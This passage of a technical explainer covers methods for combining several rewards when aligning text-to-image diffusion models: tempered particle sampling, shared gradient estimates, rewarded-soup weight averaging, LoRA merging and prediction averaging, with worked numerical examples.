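The tempering factor λ grows from 0 to 1 during sampling, which keeps the reward's influence small while the predictions are poor. In the worked example, setting λ to 0.2 and alpha to 0.1 gives the same shares as setting alpha to 0.5 without tempering, so all four particles would probably remain. λ also scales down the gradient push. In the main experiments, λ is 0.008 after the first of 100 steps, about 0.49 halfway through and 1 after about 90 steps.

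Tempering matters because alpha is tiny in practice. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.005 when combining several rewards. At that setting, a lead of 0.1 in the weighted sum multiplies a finished image's probability by about 485 million. Tempering reduces the factor for the same lead to only 1.17 after the first step. In a test with the aesthetic score as the single reward, sampling without tempering over-optimised that score even with 32 particles, and the images scored low on ImageReward, a held-out metric. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough to do well on both.

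The experiment with two rewards used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and combined the aesthetic score with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The target was

```
w · aesthetic score  +  (1 − w) · 20 · CLIPScore
```

CLIPScore ranges from about 0.2 to 0.4 in these tests and the aesthetic score from about 5 to 8, so the factor of 20 puts the two on similar scales. The sampler ran with 16 particles at w = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on each reward separately, using two training methods, and averaged their weights. They also fine-tuned a model directly on the even mixture.

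DAS reached better combinations of the two scores than any of these, without training. For a prompt asking for classic cars on a city street with people and a dog, DAS consistently drew the dog when the aesthetic weight was below 0.9, while the fine-tuned models left it out of some images. The plotted front uses the same two scores that guided the sampler, so it can't show whether DAS over-optimised them. The evidence that DAS avoids over-optimisation comes from the single-reward tests. In one of them, using 4 particles guided by PickScore on the larger model SDXL raised ImageReward, which didn't guide the sampling, from 0.82 to 1.40.

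Alpha needs tuning for each set of rewards. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), which builds on DAS, used 0.01 for the aesthetic score alone, 0.001 for CLIPScore alone and 0.005 for an even mix. Kim and colleagues recommend fixing 4 particles and 100 steps, trying alpha at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and then searching more finely around the best value. The search takes only a few rounds of sampling because nothing has to be trained.

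A handful of particles is far too few for the guarantee of reaching the tilted target to apply, and blurry predictions still determine which particles survive the early rounds. Kim, Shin and colleagues criticize both particle sampling and gradient guidance for this bias in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*. Fully denoising each candidate before scoring it would avoid the problem, but they think this requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

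DAS also needs differentiable rewards. JPEG file size is not differentiable, so reducing it required training a differentiable stand-in on 4,096 queries of the real reward. With the stand-in, DAS cut the average file from 116 to 71 kilobytes with no change in CLIPScore. But having to train a stand-in makes DAS less attractive as a training-free method.

### Estimating gradients from scores alone

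A sampler can estimate a gradient by trial and error. It adds random noise to the denoising mean several times, scores the results and moves the mean toward the noise that scored well. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Reward Soups*, use this for rewards that return only a number. If c is the denoising mean and v the variance of the step's noise, the sampler draws N standard Gaussian noises z_n and computes

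```
x_n       =  c  +  √v · z_n
gradient  =  ( 1 / (√v · N) ) · Σ  f(x_n) · z_n
```

where f(x_n) is the reward of the clean image predicted from x_n. The sampler then moves the mean by v times the gradient.

If an image is a single number, v is 0.01, and the two draws z = 1 and z = −1 score 0.6 and 0.2, the estimated gradient is 2. The mean therefore moves up by 0.02, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Estimating the gradient is much harder for real images. A compressed image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 consists of 16,384 numbers, but an estimate from 30 draws can only be a combination of 30 random directions. When the goal was a small file, 20 draws per step were enough for the prompt "snail" but not for "hippopotamus".

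The simplest way to combine several rewards is to score every draw on all of them and use the weighted sum. This takes many reward queries when the developer wants images for many trade-offs. *Sample Reward Soups* reduces the number of queries by sharing them across trade-offs. For M rewards and L sets of preference weights, M of which put all the weight on one reward, it works as follows.

1. Start all L images from the same noise.
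2. At each step, draw N noises and use the same ones for every reward.
3. For each reward, take the image that serves this reward alone. Estimate its gradient from N queries and move the image along it.
4. For each mixed set of weights, take the weighted average of the M gradients just estimated, with a correction, and move that image along the average. This costs no further queries.
5. After K steps, stop sharing. From then on, each mixed image gets its own N draws, scored on every reward.

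The sharing relies on the images being close together early in sampling. They start from the same point, and the noise at each step is large compared with the distances between them, so a sample drawn around one image's mean could almost as easily have been drawn around another's.

The correction accounts for the remaining distance. If c is the mean of the image that serves reward f alone and u the mean of a mixed image, the published formula is

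```
gradient at u  ≈  gradient at c  +  ( 1 / (√v · N) ) · Σ  f(x_n) · (c − u)
```

The method treats the same draws as if they had been made around u, which gives each one an extra offset, c − u. The second term is the average reward times this offset, so it pulls the mixed image toward the single-reward image when the average reward is positive and pushes it away when the average is negative. The result again depends on where the reward's zero lies. Yao and colleagues normalise the rewards by their mean and standard deviation. If a program does this within each batch of N draws, the average is exactly zero and the second term disappears.

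The constant also seems to be wrong. Substituting the definition of x_n into the gradient formula gives v in the correction term where the published version has √v. With v at 0.01, an average reward of 0.5 and all the weight on one reward, the published term moves the mixed image 5% of the way to the other image, while the rederived term moves it halfway. Anyone implementing the method should check the released code.

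### How many queries sharing saves

Without sharing, each of the M single-reward images needs N queries per step, and each of the L − M mixed images needs N queries for every reward. Over T steps that comes to

```
N · T · M · (L − M + 1)
```

With N = 30 draws, 50 steps, M = 2 rewards and L = 11 trade-offs, from 0:100 to 100:0 in steps of ten, sampling takes 30 × 50 × 2 × 10 = 30,000 queries per prompt. Sharing the first K steps saves N · K · M · (L − M) queries. For K = 20, that is 10,800, which leaves 19,200. Three rewards weighted in steps of a tenth have 66 trade-offs, and the same settings would take 288,000 queries without sharing and 174,600 with it.

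Sharing gradients saves queries only when someone wants several trade-offs at once. The club manager, who needs one poster at 0.8 and 0.2, would need 30 × 50 × 2, or 3,000 queries, with ordinary weighted-sum sampling. Sharing would take just as many, since the sampler would first have to guide the two single-reward images for 20 steps to obtain their gradients. The method suits a shop that shows each customer several posters, from plain to pretty, and lets them choose. Even with sharing, six trade-offs for one prompt took about 21 minutes on a workstation graphics card.

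Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches by hypervolume, the size of the region of reward space that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With six trade-offs and comparable quality, sharing reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1.8 when aesthetics was paired with compressibility or PickScore, and by a factor of 2.7 when it was paired with HPSv2.

Those factors are larger than the formula implies. For six trade-offs, sharing during the first 20 steps cuts the count from 15,000 to 10,200, a factor of 1.5. The reported factors are larger because the sharing sampler always used 30 draws and saved queries by sharing for longer, while the ordinary sampler saved them by using only 6 to 26 draws per reward. So the reported gains mostly show that, when queries are limited, sharing good gradients among several images works better than computing poor ones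 for each image separately.

An ablation test varied only the number of shared steps. Even sharing through all 50 steps gave a reasonable range of trade-offs. Switching to separate queries earlier improved the results, and with 20 or fewer shared steps they came close to those of the full weighted sum. In a control run, the sampler used no reward for the first K steps and the weighted sum afterwards. Its front was clearly worse, so the shared gradients carry useful information.

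This ablation is better evidence than the theory. The paper bounds the error from reusing draws, but with 30 draws the bound is informative only if the two means are less than about 0.07 standard deviations of the noise apart. The overlap measurements don't show that the means are that close. During the first 20 steps, more than half of the image's dimensions had an overlap coefficient above 0.4, where 1 means identical distributions. A coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to means 2.7 standard deviations apart.

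Sampling this way can still over-optimise a reward. In the runs that combined aesthetics and HPSv2, CLIP similarity to the prompt was used as a held-out metric. CLIP similarity was 0.257 for the base model, 0.255 at an aesthetic weight of 0.6, and 0.232 when aesthetics had all the weight. Some weight should therefore stay on a reward that depends on the prompt.

### Changing the weights along the way

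So far the preference weights have stayed the same at every step. Varying them could help, because a diffusion model tends to settle the layout of a picture early and the fine texture late. For example, it settles the number of lamps over the double bass well before the glow on its varnish. A sampler could therefore give fidelity more weight at the start and beauty more weight at the end.

DyMO (Xie and Gong, 2025) requires no training and schedules its objectives dynamically during sampling. One objective is dedicated to semantic alignment, the match between the image's content and the prompt. Yao and colleagues still class DyMO as a single-reward method because it aims to improve alignment rather than offer a choice of trade-offs.

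*RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to set the weights. The sampler generates and edits images using differentiable rewards for semantic alignment, visual quality, the placement of details, object consistency and human preference, plus a reward from a model that answers questions about the image. Before sampling, the program breaks the prompt into basic elements of meaning. At every step, it recomputes the weights from those elements, the current scores and the stage of denoising. The sampler then moves the image along the gradient of the weighted total, with a KL term to restrain the move, and adds some fresh noise.

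An automatic policy like this also has a drawback for users with their own preferences. The weights in *RewardFlow* depend on the prompt and the state of the image, so the policy would set them the same way for the manager and the hallway buyer, who typed the same prompt. A developer could multiply the automatic weights by each user's preferences, but the result would no longer correspond to a fixed weighted sum. Even a simple schedule has this problem. If the fidelity weight falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6, it averages 0.8, but the images need not follow the manager's tilted target for 0.8.

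Particle sampling can avoid this. In the weight formula for DAS, the rewards in the new and old terms can use different preference weights, as long as each new term is reused unchanged as the old term at the next step. The intermediate terms still cancel, so only the final step's preference weights remain in the product. A sampler could therefore favour fidelity early, finish on the user's own weights and, given enough particles, still aim at exactly the user's target.

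## Tuning one model per reward and averaging their weights

Steering the sampler takes extra computation for every image. Fine-tuning is done in advance, before anyone knows how a particular user will weigh the rewards. Rewarded soup, which Rame and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore fine-tunes a separate model for each reward and averages the models' parameters once a user has stated a preference.

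### The recipe

1. Take one pre-trained model and fine-tune a copy of it on each reward, using the same training method and settings every time.
2. For each user, choose a non-negative coefficient for each specialist, with the coefficients summing to one. Multiply every parameter of each specialist by its coefficient and add up the results.
3. Generate images with the averaged model, which is as large and as fast as a single specialist.

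If θ_i stands for all the parameters of specialist i and c_i for its coefficient, the averaged model is

```
θ(c)  =  c1·θ1  +  c2·θ2  +  ...  +  cN·θN
```

Suppose one parameter equals 0.30 in the fidelity specialist and 0.50 in the beauty specialist. Averaging them with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.34 for the club manager's model, and swapping the coefficients gives 0.46 for the hallway buyer's model.

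The simplest choice of coefficients is the user's preference weights. A developer can also build several averaged models, generate images with each for some validation prompts, and keep the model that does best on the user's weighted sum of rewards. This takes some sampling but no further training. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found both choices close to optimal.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run the validation check anyway. Instead of stating weights, users repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, and a statistical model infers the weights, which then serve as coefficients. In image captioning, after 100 choices per simulated user, the resulting models won 77% of the decided comparisons with an even average of all the specialists. But when the researchers scored the candidates using the inferred weights, a single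 specialist beat the personalised average in 125 of 126 settings. Averaging 21 specialists may have diluted each one too much.

The standard alternative, which Rame and colleagues use as their reference method, mixes the rewards before training, which requires a new training run for every preference. Averaging the parameters after training avoids this, but it isn't obvious that it should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters and the average of two good networks can be useless.

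### Two hypotheses and a straight line

Rame and colleagues state what has to be true as two working hypotheses. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the images from a model with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is that, for every reward and every choice of coefficients,

```
R_k( c1·θ1 + ... + cN·θN )   ≥   c1·R_k(θ1) + ... + cN·R_k(θN)
```

In words, the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the specialists do on average. In the earlier table of invented examples, model A scores 0.90 on fidelity and 0.30 on beauty, and model D scores 0.40 and 0.85. If these are the specialists, a model that averages their weights equally would have to score at least 0.65 on fidelity and 0.575 on beauty.

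One can test this hypothesis by plotting the two specialists and the models averaged from them, for coefficients from 0 to 1, with one reward on each axis. If the hypothesis holds, no averaged model falls below the straight line between the specialists. The test is not very demanding, because a developer could reach any point on the line by picking one of the two specialists at random for each image.

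The plot can also make an averaged model look better than it is. An even average that scored 0.85 on fidelity and 0.45 on beauty would lie above the line, but its beauty score would be below the required 0.575. A user who asked for an even balance would get a model that leans toward fidelity. Each reward is therefore also worth plotting against the coefficient.

The second hypothesis is that the averaged models cover the Pareto front, meaning that for every model θ on the front, some coefficients c give R_k(θ(c)) = R_k(θ) for every reward k. If so, for any preference weights, some averaged model is optimal, although its coefficients may differ from those weights. The true front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues approximate it with models trained on mixed rewards.

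The first hypothesis extends an older idea called linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly connected if performance doesn't collapse anywhere on the straight line between their parameters. Networks trained separately from scratch usually aren't connected, partly because the same feature can end up in different neurons, so averaging blends unrelated features. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model tend to stay close enough together to be connected. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training in a news-summarisation task and a captioning task, and averaging still worked well. They expect it to work less well when rewards conflict strongly, because the fine-tuned models then move further apart.

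Averaging the weights of linearly connected models does not always give the best results. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) interpolated between pairs of language models tuned on different tasks. The pairs appeared linearly connected on the combined data, but choosing the right model for each input gave better results than any average.

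### Why it should work for quadratic rewards

The theoretical argument uses the fact that a smooth function is close to a parabola near its maximum. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. Fidelity is 1 − θ², with its maximum at 0, and beauty is 1 − (1 − θ)², with its maximum at 1. Each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The even average, at 0.5, scores 0.75 on both, above the 0.5 that the first hypothesis requires. Any function that curves downward everywhere also meets this hypothesis, because it never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

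The second hypothesis needs more. In the simplest case, each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its specialist:

```
R_i(θ)  =  R_i(θ_i)  −  h_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²
```

Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best model for preference weights w_i:

```
θ_best  =  ( w1·h1·θ1 + ... + wN·hN·θN )  /  ( w1·h1 + ... + wN·hN )
```

Each user's best model is an average of the specialists, so the rewarded soup contains it. But the right coefficients are proportional to w_i·h_i, not to w_i. If beauty falls off four times as steeply as fidelity, the manager's weights of 0.8 for fidelity and 0.2 for beauty lead to an even average. Using the weights directly as coefficients would give the manager too little beauty.

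In a real network, the two rewards differ in how strongly they depend on each parameter. A reward's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes how sharply the reward curves in each direction. Rame and colleagues assume that the two Hessians are co-diagonalisable, meaning they share the same principal directions but can have different curvatures along them. The best model then needs a separate coefficient for each direction, but the rewarded soup uses the same one for all of them.

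For example, suppose that fidelity curves ten times as sharply as beauty along parameter a, and beauty ten times as sharply as fidelity along parameter b. The best model for equal preferences takes its value of a mostly from the fidelity specialist and its value of b mostly from the beauty specialist. If each specialist again scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, this model scores 0.92 on both rewards, compared with 0.75 for the even average of the specialists.

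Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. If M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, the best averaged model's weighted sum falls short of the optimum by at most

```
w1² · w2² · (M − 1)²  /  [ w1 · w2 · (M − 1)² + M ]
```

on the same scale. With equal weights, this comes to 0.03 for M = 2 and 0.17 for M = 10, so the example above is the worst case. There is no loss when M is 1.

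The argument also assumes that the specialists are close together, since the parabola is only a local approximation, and that each has maximized its own reward. The second assumption is doubtful for image generators, where a KL penalty or a fixed number of steps often ends training before the reward peaks.

### The original diffusion experiment

Rame and colleagues first tested the idea on image generation with a diffusion model of 2.2 billion parameters, roughly as good as Stable Diffusion at the time. Their two aesthetic rewards were *ava*, trained on 250,000 images from a dataset of rated photographs, and *cafe*, trained on 3,500 real-life and manga images.

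The base model generated 10,000 images from caption prompts. For each reward, the researchers dropped the lower-scoring half and rescaled the remaining scores so that the lowest was 0 and the average 1. They then trained a copy of the model to denoise the images they kept, multiplying each image's loss by its rescaled score. Training changed only about 10% of the parameters, mainly in the layers through which the prompt influences the image. They did this once, whereas Fan and colleagues kept generating new images from the updated model.

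In the evaluation, each model generated 1,000 images from held-out prompts, and all models started from the same noise for a given prompt. The averaged models passed the straight-line test and also achieved a better front than the models trained on mixed rewards. Their images stayed coherent, judging by standard measures of realism and prompt alignment.

Training on *ava* also raised the *cafe* score, but the model tuned on *cafe* did poorly on *ava*. Averaging the two models' weights with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 for the *cafe* model still produced a model that beat the one tuned on *ava* on both rewards.

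The quadratic argument places the *ava* specialist at the maximum of *ava*, so mixing its weights with others could only lower that score. Since mixing raised it, training must have stopped short of the maximum. Rame and colleagues speculate that averaging also smooths out some of the randomness of training, which could explain why it sometimes beats training on mixed rewards.

The experiment is weak evidence for a choice like the one between the manager and the hallway buyer, because both rewards measure aesthetics and Rame and colleagues call them arguably similar. When they added a third reward, which favoured safe images and conflicted with image quality, training on the mixture scored higher than averaging. Some later comparisons on image models also favour other methods.

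### Averaging LoRA adapters

Many developers now tune a LoRA adapter instead of the model's own parameters. For a weight matrix W, the adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, and the tuned layer uses W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a fixed constant. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W.

There are two ways to average such adapters. Averaging the products, c1·B1A1 + c2·B2A2, gives the same result as averaging the full models. Averaging the A's and the B's separately and then multiplying the two averages can give a different result, even when each matrix is a single number and the coefficients are equal.

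| Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Average of the products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2, A = 3 | B = 4, A = 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B = 1, A = 1 | B = −1, A = −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B = 0.6, A = 1.0 | B = 0.2, A = 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

In the second row, both specialists make exactly the same change to the model, and averaging the factors wipes it out. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) writes out the general result for two adapters:

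```
c1²·B1A1  +  c2²·B2A2  +  c1·c2·( B1A2 + B2A1 )
```

The manager's coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, so the fidelity update counts 16 times as much as the beauty update instead of 4 times. The last two terms each combine one specialist's B with the other's A, which were never trained together.

The shrinkage gets worse with more adapters. In an even average of eight, each specialist's own update shrinks to 1/64 of its original size instead of 1/8. The first runs in *Mostly Reading* (2026) had this error. Multiplying each factor by the square root of its coefficient corrects the scale but leaves the cross terms in place.

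Shen and colleagues give an exact formula for the gap. For two adapters, the factor-averaged update minus the correct one is

```
− c1 · c2 · ( B1 − B2 ) · ( A1 − A2 )
```

The gap disappears if the specialists share the same A or the same B. LoRA training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B. If every specialist starts with the same random A, and A changes little during training, the gap should therefore be small, as in the table's third row. Freezing this shared A removes the gap completely.

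An exact average is also possible without this precaution. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) describes joining N adapters into one larger adapter, with each factor divided by the square root of N. The product is then exactly the mean update, but the rank is N times as high. For unequal coefficients, each adapter's factors are multiplied by the square root of its coefficient instead. If the adapter has to stay small, a developer can compress the mean update to the original rank with a singular value decomposition, which loses some detail. *Latent Merger* (2026) includes this method as a baseline.

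Recent measurements suggest that the difference between averaging the full updates and averaging the factors is often small in practice. Lotfi and colleagues merged ten language-model adapters and evaluated the result on 256 tasks. Averaging the full updates did slightly better, but the two methods were comparable, which they attribute to the adapters' shared starting point. Shen and colleagues averaged the factors in their main experiments. When they switched to exact averaging in a control experiment, their qualitative conclusions about which way of estimating the coefficients worked better did not change.

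Averaging the full updates also lets the adapters have different ranks. Averaging their factors doesn't, because matrices of different shapes can't be added. Xie, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested different ranks on language models of three sizes in *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks*. Average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.8 percentage points compared with the best equal-rank setting. A fidelity specialist could therefore have a larger adapter than a beauty specialist. These measurements all come from language models, so an image developer should compare averaging the factors with averaging the full updates on a few prompts, or simply average the full updates, which is exact.

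### From DRaFT to repeated averaging

DRaFT and AlignProp, both from 2023, were early methods for tuning diffusion models with the gradient of a reward. They pass the gradient back through the denoising steps to the parameters of a LoRA adapter, so the reward must be differentiable. The DRaFT-K variant saves memory by passing it back through only the last K steps. Both papers also interpolated between adapters tuned on different rewards.

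*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) builds its rewarded-soup baseline by using DRaFT-K to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo separately on four rewards, then taking weighted combinations of the adapters.

Averaging is also useful when no user is choosing a trade-off. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* averages the LoRA updates of models tuned on different reward configurations, because the models had complementary strengths and failures. The full recipe raised FLUX.2-dev's score from 1133 to 1202 on a public leaderboard based on blind comparisons by users. It is unclear how much of that gain is due to averaging, since the recipe also changed the rewards.

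*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the averaging over several rounds. In each round, it briefly tunes one adapter per reward, averages the adapters and adds the result to the base model. The next round starts from the resulting model. An ordinary rewarded soup is a single round. After four rounds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a score for placing the requested objects correctly was 36% higher than the base model's, and a score for legible text was 56% higher. Three held-out metrics also improved, by 2% to 20%.

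The one-parameter example shows why repetition can help. If beauty falls off four times as steeply as fidelity, the best model for equal preferences is at 0.8, but an even average of fully trained specialists is at 0.5. Short rounds give the steeper reward more influence, so the process settles closer to 0.8. In this example, it would settle at 0.71 with the largest step that Chen and colleagues' proof allows, and it approaches 0.8 only as the steps become very small. Their claim that it converges to the joint optimum therefore seems too strong. Repetition also reduces flexibility somewhat, because the coefficients from earlier rounds become part of the new base model.

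### Averaging models trained on different data

In *Diffusion Soup*, Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues average diffusion models that differ in their training data instead of their rewards. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on nine subjects, such as animals, food and vehicles, using about 1,000 attractive images for each. The base model scored 0.30 on ImageReward, and a model tuned on all the images together scored 0.34. The best of the nine models scored 0.42, and averaging all nine equally raised the score to 0.45. None of these models was trained on ImageReward. Removing any one model from the average lowered the score by at most 0.01, so a developer can withdraw a data source without retraining.

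Biggs and colleagues explain this with a first-order approximation. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the network's prediction changes roughly in proportion, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions. Rame and colleagues make the same argument and show that the approximation error grows with the square of the distance between the fine-tuned models' parameters.

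Biggs and colleagues also argue that a model with evenly averaged parameters samples approximately from the geometric mean of the specialists' distributions. If each specialist matches the tilted target for its own reward, a weighted product of this kind gives the tilted target for the combined reward. Averaging the parameters could therefore come close to that target, but only if the specialists are close together and the sampler's errors on unfinished images are small.

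## Running the tuned models together and averaging their predictions

Prediction averaging runs the specialists separately and averages their outputs at every sampling step, using the user's preference weights. It requires no reward queries. Unlike weight averaging, which merges the specialists into one network before sampling begins, it adds another network run at each step for every extra specialist. Cheng and colleagues call their version Diffusion Blend.

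### From the tilted target to an average

Dividing a denoising network's noise estimate by the standard deviation of the noise and reversing its sign gives an approximation of the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. This gradient, called the score function (unrelated to the score a reward gives), points toward noisy images that are more likely under the model. Averaging noise estimates is therefore the same as averaging score functions.

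The derivation starts by asking which score function would lead exactly to the tilted target. Let p_t be the density of the base model's images after noise has been added, and q_t the density of the target's images after the same noise. Then

```
q_t(x)  =  C · ∫ p_base(y) · exp( r(y) / alpha ) · noise(x − y) dy
```

where C is a constant and the last factor is the probability density of the noise that turns the clean image y into x. By Bayes' rule, p_base(y) · noise(x − y) / p_t(x) is the probability density that the noisy image x came from y. The integral is therefore an average over the clean images that x might still become:

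```
q_t(x)  =  C · p_t(x) · E[ exp( r(x0) / alpha )  |  x_t = x ]
```

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient shows that the target's score function is the base model's plus a control term:

```
u  =  ∇ log E[ exp( r(x0) / alpha )  |  x_t ]
```

Up to this point everything is exact. But the control term for a sum of two rewards isn't the sum of their control terms, because the average sits between the logarithm and the exponential. Cheng and colleagues swap the average and the exponential, so that the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

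```
u  ≈  ∇ E[ r(x0) / alpha  |  x_t ]
```

This expression is linear in the reward, so the control term for w1·r1 + w2·r2 is w1·u1 + w2·u2. The preference weights sum to one, so adding this to the base model's score function gives the weighted average of the specialists' score functions. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting sampler DB-MPA.

A model fully fine-tuned on one reward has learned the exact control term for that reward, so the sampler never computes the swapped expression. The remaining error is the swap's error for the combined reward minus the weighted average of its errors for the separate rewards, and the two can partly cancel.

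### When the error grows

Cheng and colleagues bound the error of the swap for a single reward. The bound includes the standard deviation of exp(r/alpha) divided by its mean, both taken over the clean images that the noisy one might become. If one in a hundred of those images scores 1 and the rest score 0, this ratio is 0.17 when alpha is 1. It rises to 9.9 when alpha is 0.1, the value in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, because the rare good image then dominates the mean.

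The other parts measure how the uncertainty about the reward changes from one noisy image to another. The error disappears if the final reward is the sum of a value that depends only on the noisy image and independent random variation. It is also small near the end of sampling, when the image is nearly final. The error therefore arises mainly in the early steps, and it grows as alpha shrinks.

Averaging predictions can overrate an image, as it does with the half-formed poster from the first section, which is equally likely to turn out exact or beautiful but never both. With equal weights and alpha at 0.25, the poster's correct factor is 7.4. Each specialist assigns it the average of exp(4) and 1, which is 27.8, so the weighted geometric mean is also 27.8. A poster certain to come out decent on both rewards gets 11.0, so the sampler favors the half-formed one. By Hölder's inequality, the implied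 factor is never below the correct one. The method overrates images early in sampling, when they could still score well on either reward but not on both.

The derivation also assumes that every specialist has reached its own tilted target and that all of them use the same alpha. Cheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 using Fan and colleagues' method on only 25 prompts about coloured objects, partly because training converges reliably at that size. DB-MPA reached better trade-offs than weight averaging both in this experiment and in a later one with 550 prompts.

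### A one-dimensional example

Replace the image with a single number x. The base model draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, alpha is 1, and the two rewards have equal weights:

```
r1  =  −(x − 3)² / 2          r2  =  −4 · (x + 3)²
```

The first reward peaks at 3, and the second peaks at −3 and is eight times as steep. All the tilted targets are normal distributions, so their means and variances can be calculated exactly.

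| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Second specialist | −2.67 | 0.11 |
| True target for equal weights | −1.91 | 0.18 |

The true mean lies closer to the second specialist's mean because the steeper reward constrains x more tightly. If each specialist were a model whose only parameter is its mean, weight averaging would give −0.58, which does not account for the difference in steepness.

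Averaging the score functions takes the steepness into account. A normal distribution's score function is the distance back to the mean divided by the variance, so the second specialist, which has the smaller variance, has more influence on the average. Without noise, the two scores cancel at −1.91, exactly the correct value.

Adding noise of variance 1 raises the variances to 1.50 and 1.11, so the specialists pull with more similar strength and the balance point moves to −0.89. The true target's mean should still be −1.91, since adding noise doesn't move the mean. With much more noise, the balance point approaches −0.58, the same result as weight averaging.

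A real sampler passes through all these noise levels. If it starts from very heavy noise and takes many tiny steps, adding fresh noise at each one, the final numbers average −1.33. This sampler in effect weights each specialist by one over its standard deviation, but the correct weight is one over its variance. Prediction averaging therefore removes a little more than half of the error from weight averaging in this example.

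### Drawing one specialist at each step

Running two specialists takes about twice as much compute as running one. Cheng and colleagues avoid this with a variant called DB-MPA-LS. At each step, the sampler picks one specialist at random, with probabilities equal to the preference weights, and uses only its prediction. For the club manager, the fidelity specialist would handle about 40 of 50 steps and the beauty specialist about 10. If the specialists are LoRA adapters on a shared base model, the program only has to switch adapters.

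This works because the random choices average out over many small steps. The expected movement at each step is the same as in DB-MPA, and the random choice only adds variation around it. Halving the step size quarters the variance that each choice adds but only doubles the number of choices, so the total variance halves. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many steps, both samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. The choices must be independent of one another and of the image.

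In the experiments, the two samplers reached nearly the same trade-offs. The approximation should be worse for models that generate an image in very few steps. With four steps and the manager's weights, the beauty specialist has a 41% chance of never being used. DB-MPA-LS also has DB-MPA's error, since it approximates the same average.

### Changing the strength of the KL penalty

The same swap lets a user adjust alpha after training. Dividing alpha by a factor k multiplies the approximate control term by k, so the sampler can combine the base model with one specialist:

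```
prediction  =  (1 − k) · base model  +  k · specialist
```

Setting k to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the specialist. Raising k to 2 imitates a model trained with half the KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues call this third algorithm DB-KLA. They applied it to a specialist tuned on ImageReward at alpha 0.1 and compared the results with models retrained at penalties from five times as strong to half as strong. The average reward closely followed that of the retrained models, and with k above 1, DB-KLA sometimes got an object's colour right when the retrained model got it wrong.

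The one-dimensional example gives some reason for caution, because adjusting k changes the reward's strength too much. For the second specialist, weakening the reward by setting k to 0.5 should give a mean of −2.40, but a sampler with very small steps gives −2.00. Strengthening it by setting k to 2 should give −2.82 but gives −2.96.

Random drawing can't replace the average when k is above 1, because the base model's weight is then negative. A user can set both the trade-off and the penalty by replacing the specialist's prediction in the formula with a weighted average of several specialists' predictions. The sampler then has to run the base model too.

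### DeRaDiff: mixing the steps themselves

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same sampler in a different way. It starts from the identity that, for finished images, raising the base model's distribution to the power 1 − k and the specialist's to the power k gives the target for a penalty of alpha/k. It then applies the same formula to each denoising step, that is, to the distribution of the next image given the current one. This is also an approximation, because the identity doesn't hold exactly for single steps.

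Its advantage is that a denoising step is a Gaussian, and a weighted product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian. If the base model's step has mean m0 and variance v0, and the specialist's has m1 and v1, the mixed step has

```
variance  v  =  1 / [ (1 − k)/v0  +  k/v1 ]
mean         =  v · [ (1 − k)·m0/v0  +  k·m1/v1 ]
```

When the variances are equal, the mean is the plain weighted average and the method matches DB-KLA. The proof assumes that k is between 0 and 1. When k is greater than 1, the formula can produce a negative variance if the two variances differ.

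Manujith and colleagues tested this on SDXL models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected images, with penalty strengths from 500 to 10,000 on that method's scale. For k of at most 1, the average PickScore over 500 prompts differed from that of a model retrained at the same strength by 0.15% on average. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because PickScore itself hardly changed. When they started from the model trained at 2,000, the errors for the three stronger penalties averaged about 0.0002. Using that model's own score, 0.2313, as the estimate for all three would have been nearly as accurate.

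The test on over-optimised models is more informative. The model trained with a penalty of 250 produced images with visibly distorted colours and contrast. Manujith and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical distance between two sets of images, between its images and those of the healthy model trained at 2,000. Mixing the distorted model with the base model reduced this distance from 73.0 to 50.7. For a mildly over-optimised model, the distance barely fell, from 50.0 to 48.4. Imitating weaker penalties worked less well. Using the model trained at 2,000 to imitate the one trained at 500 gave a PickScore of 0.2243, compared with 0.2273 for the model being imitated.

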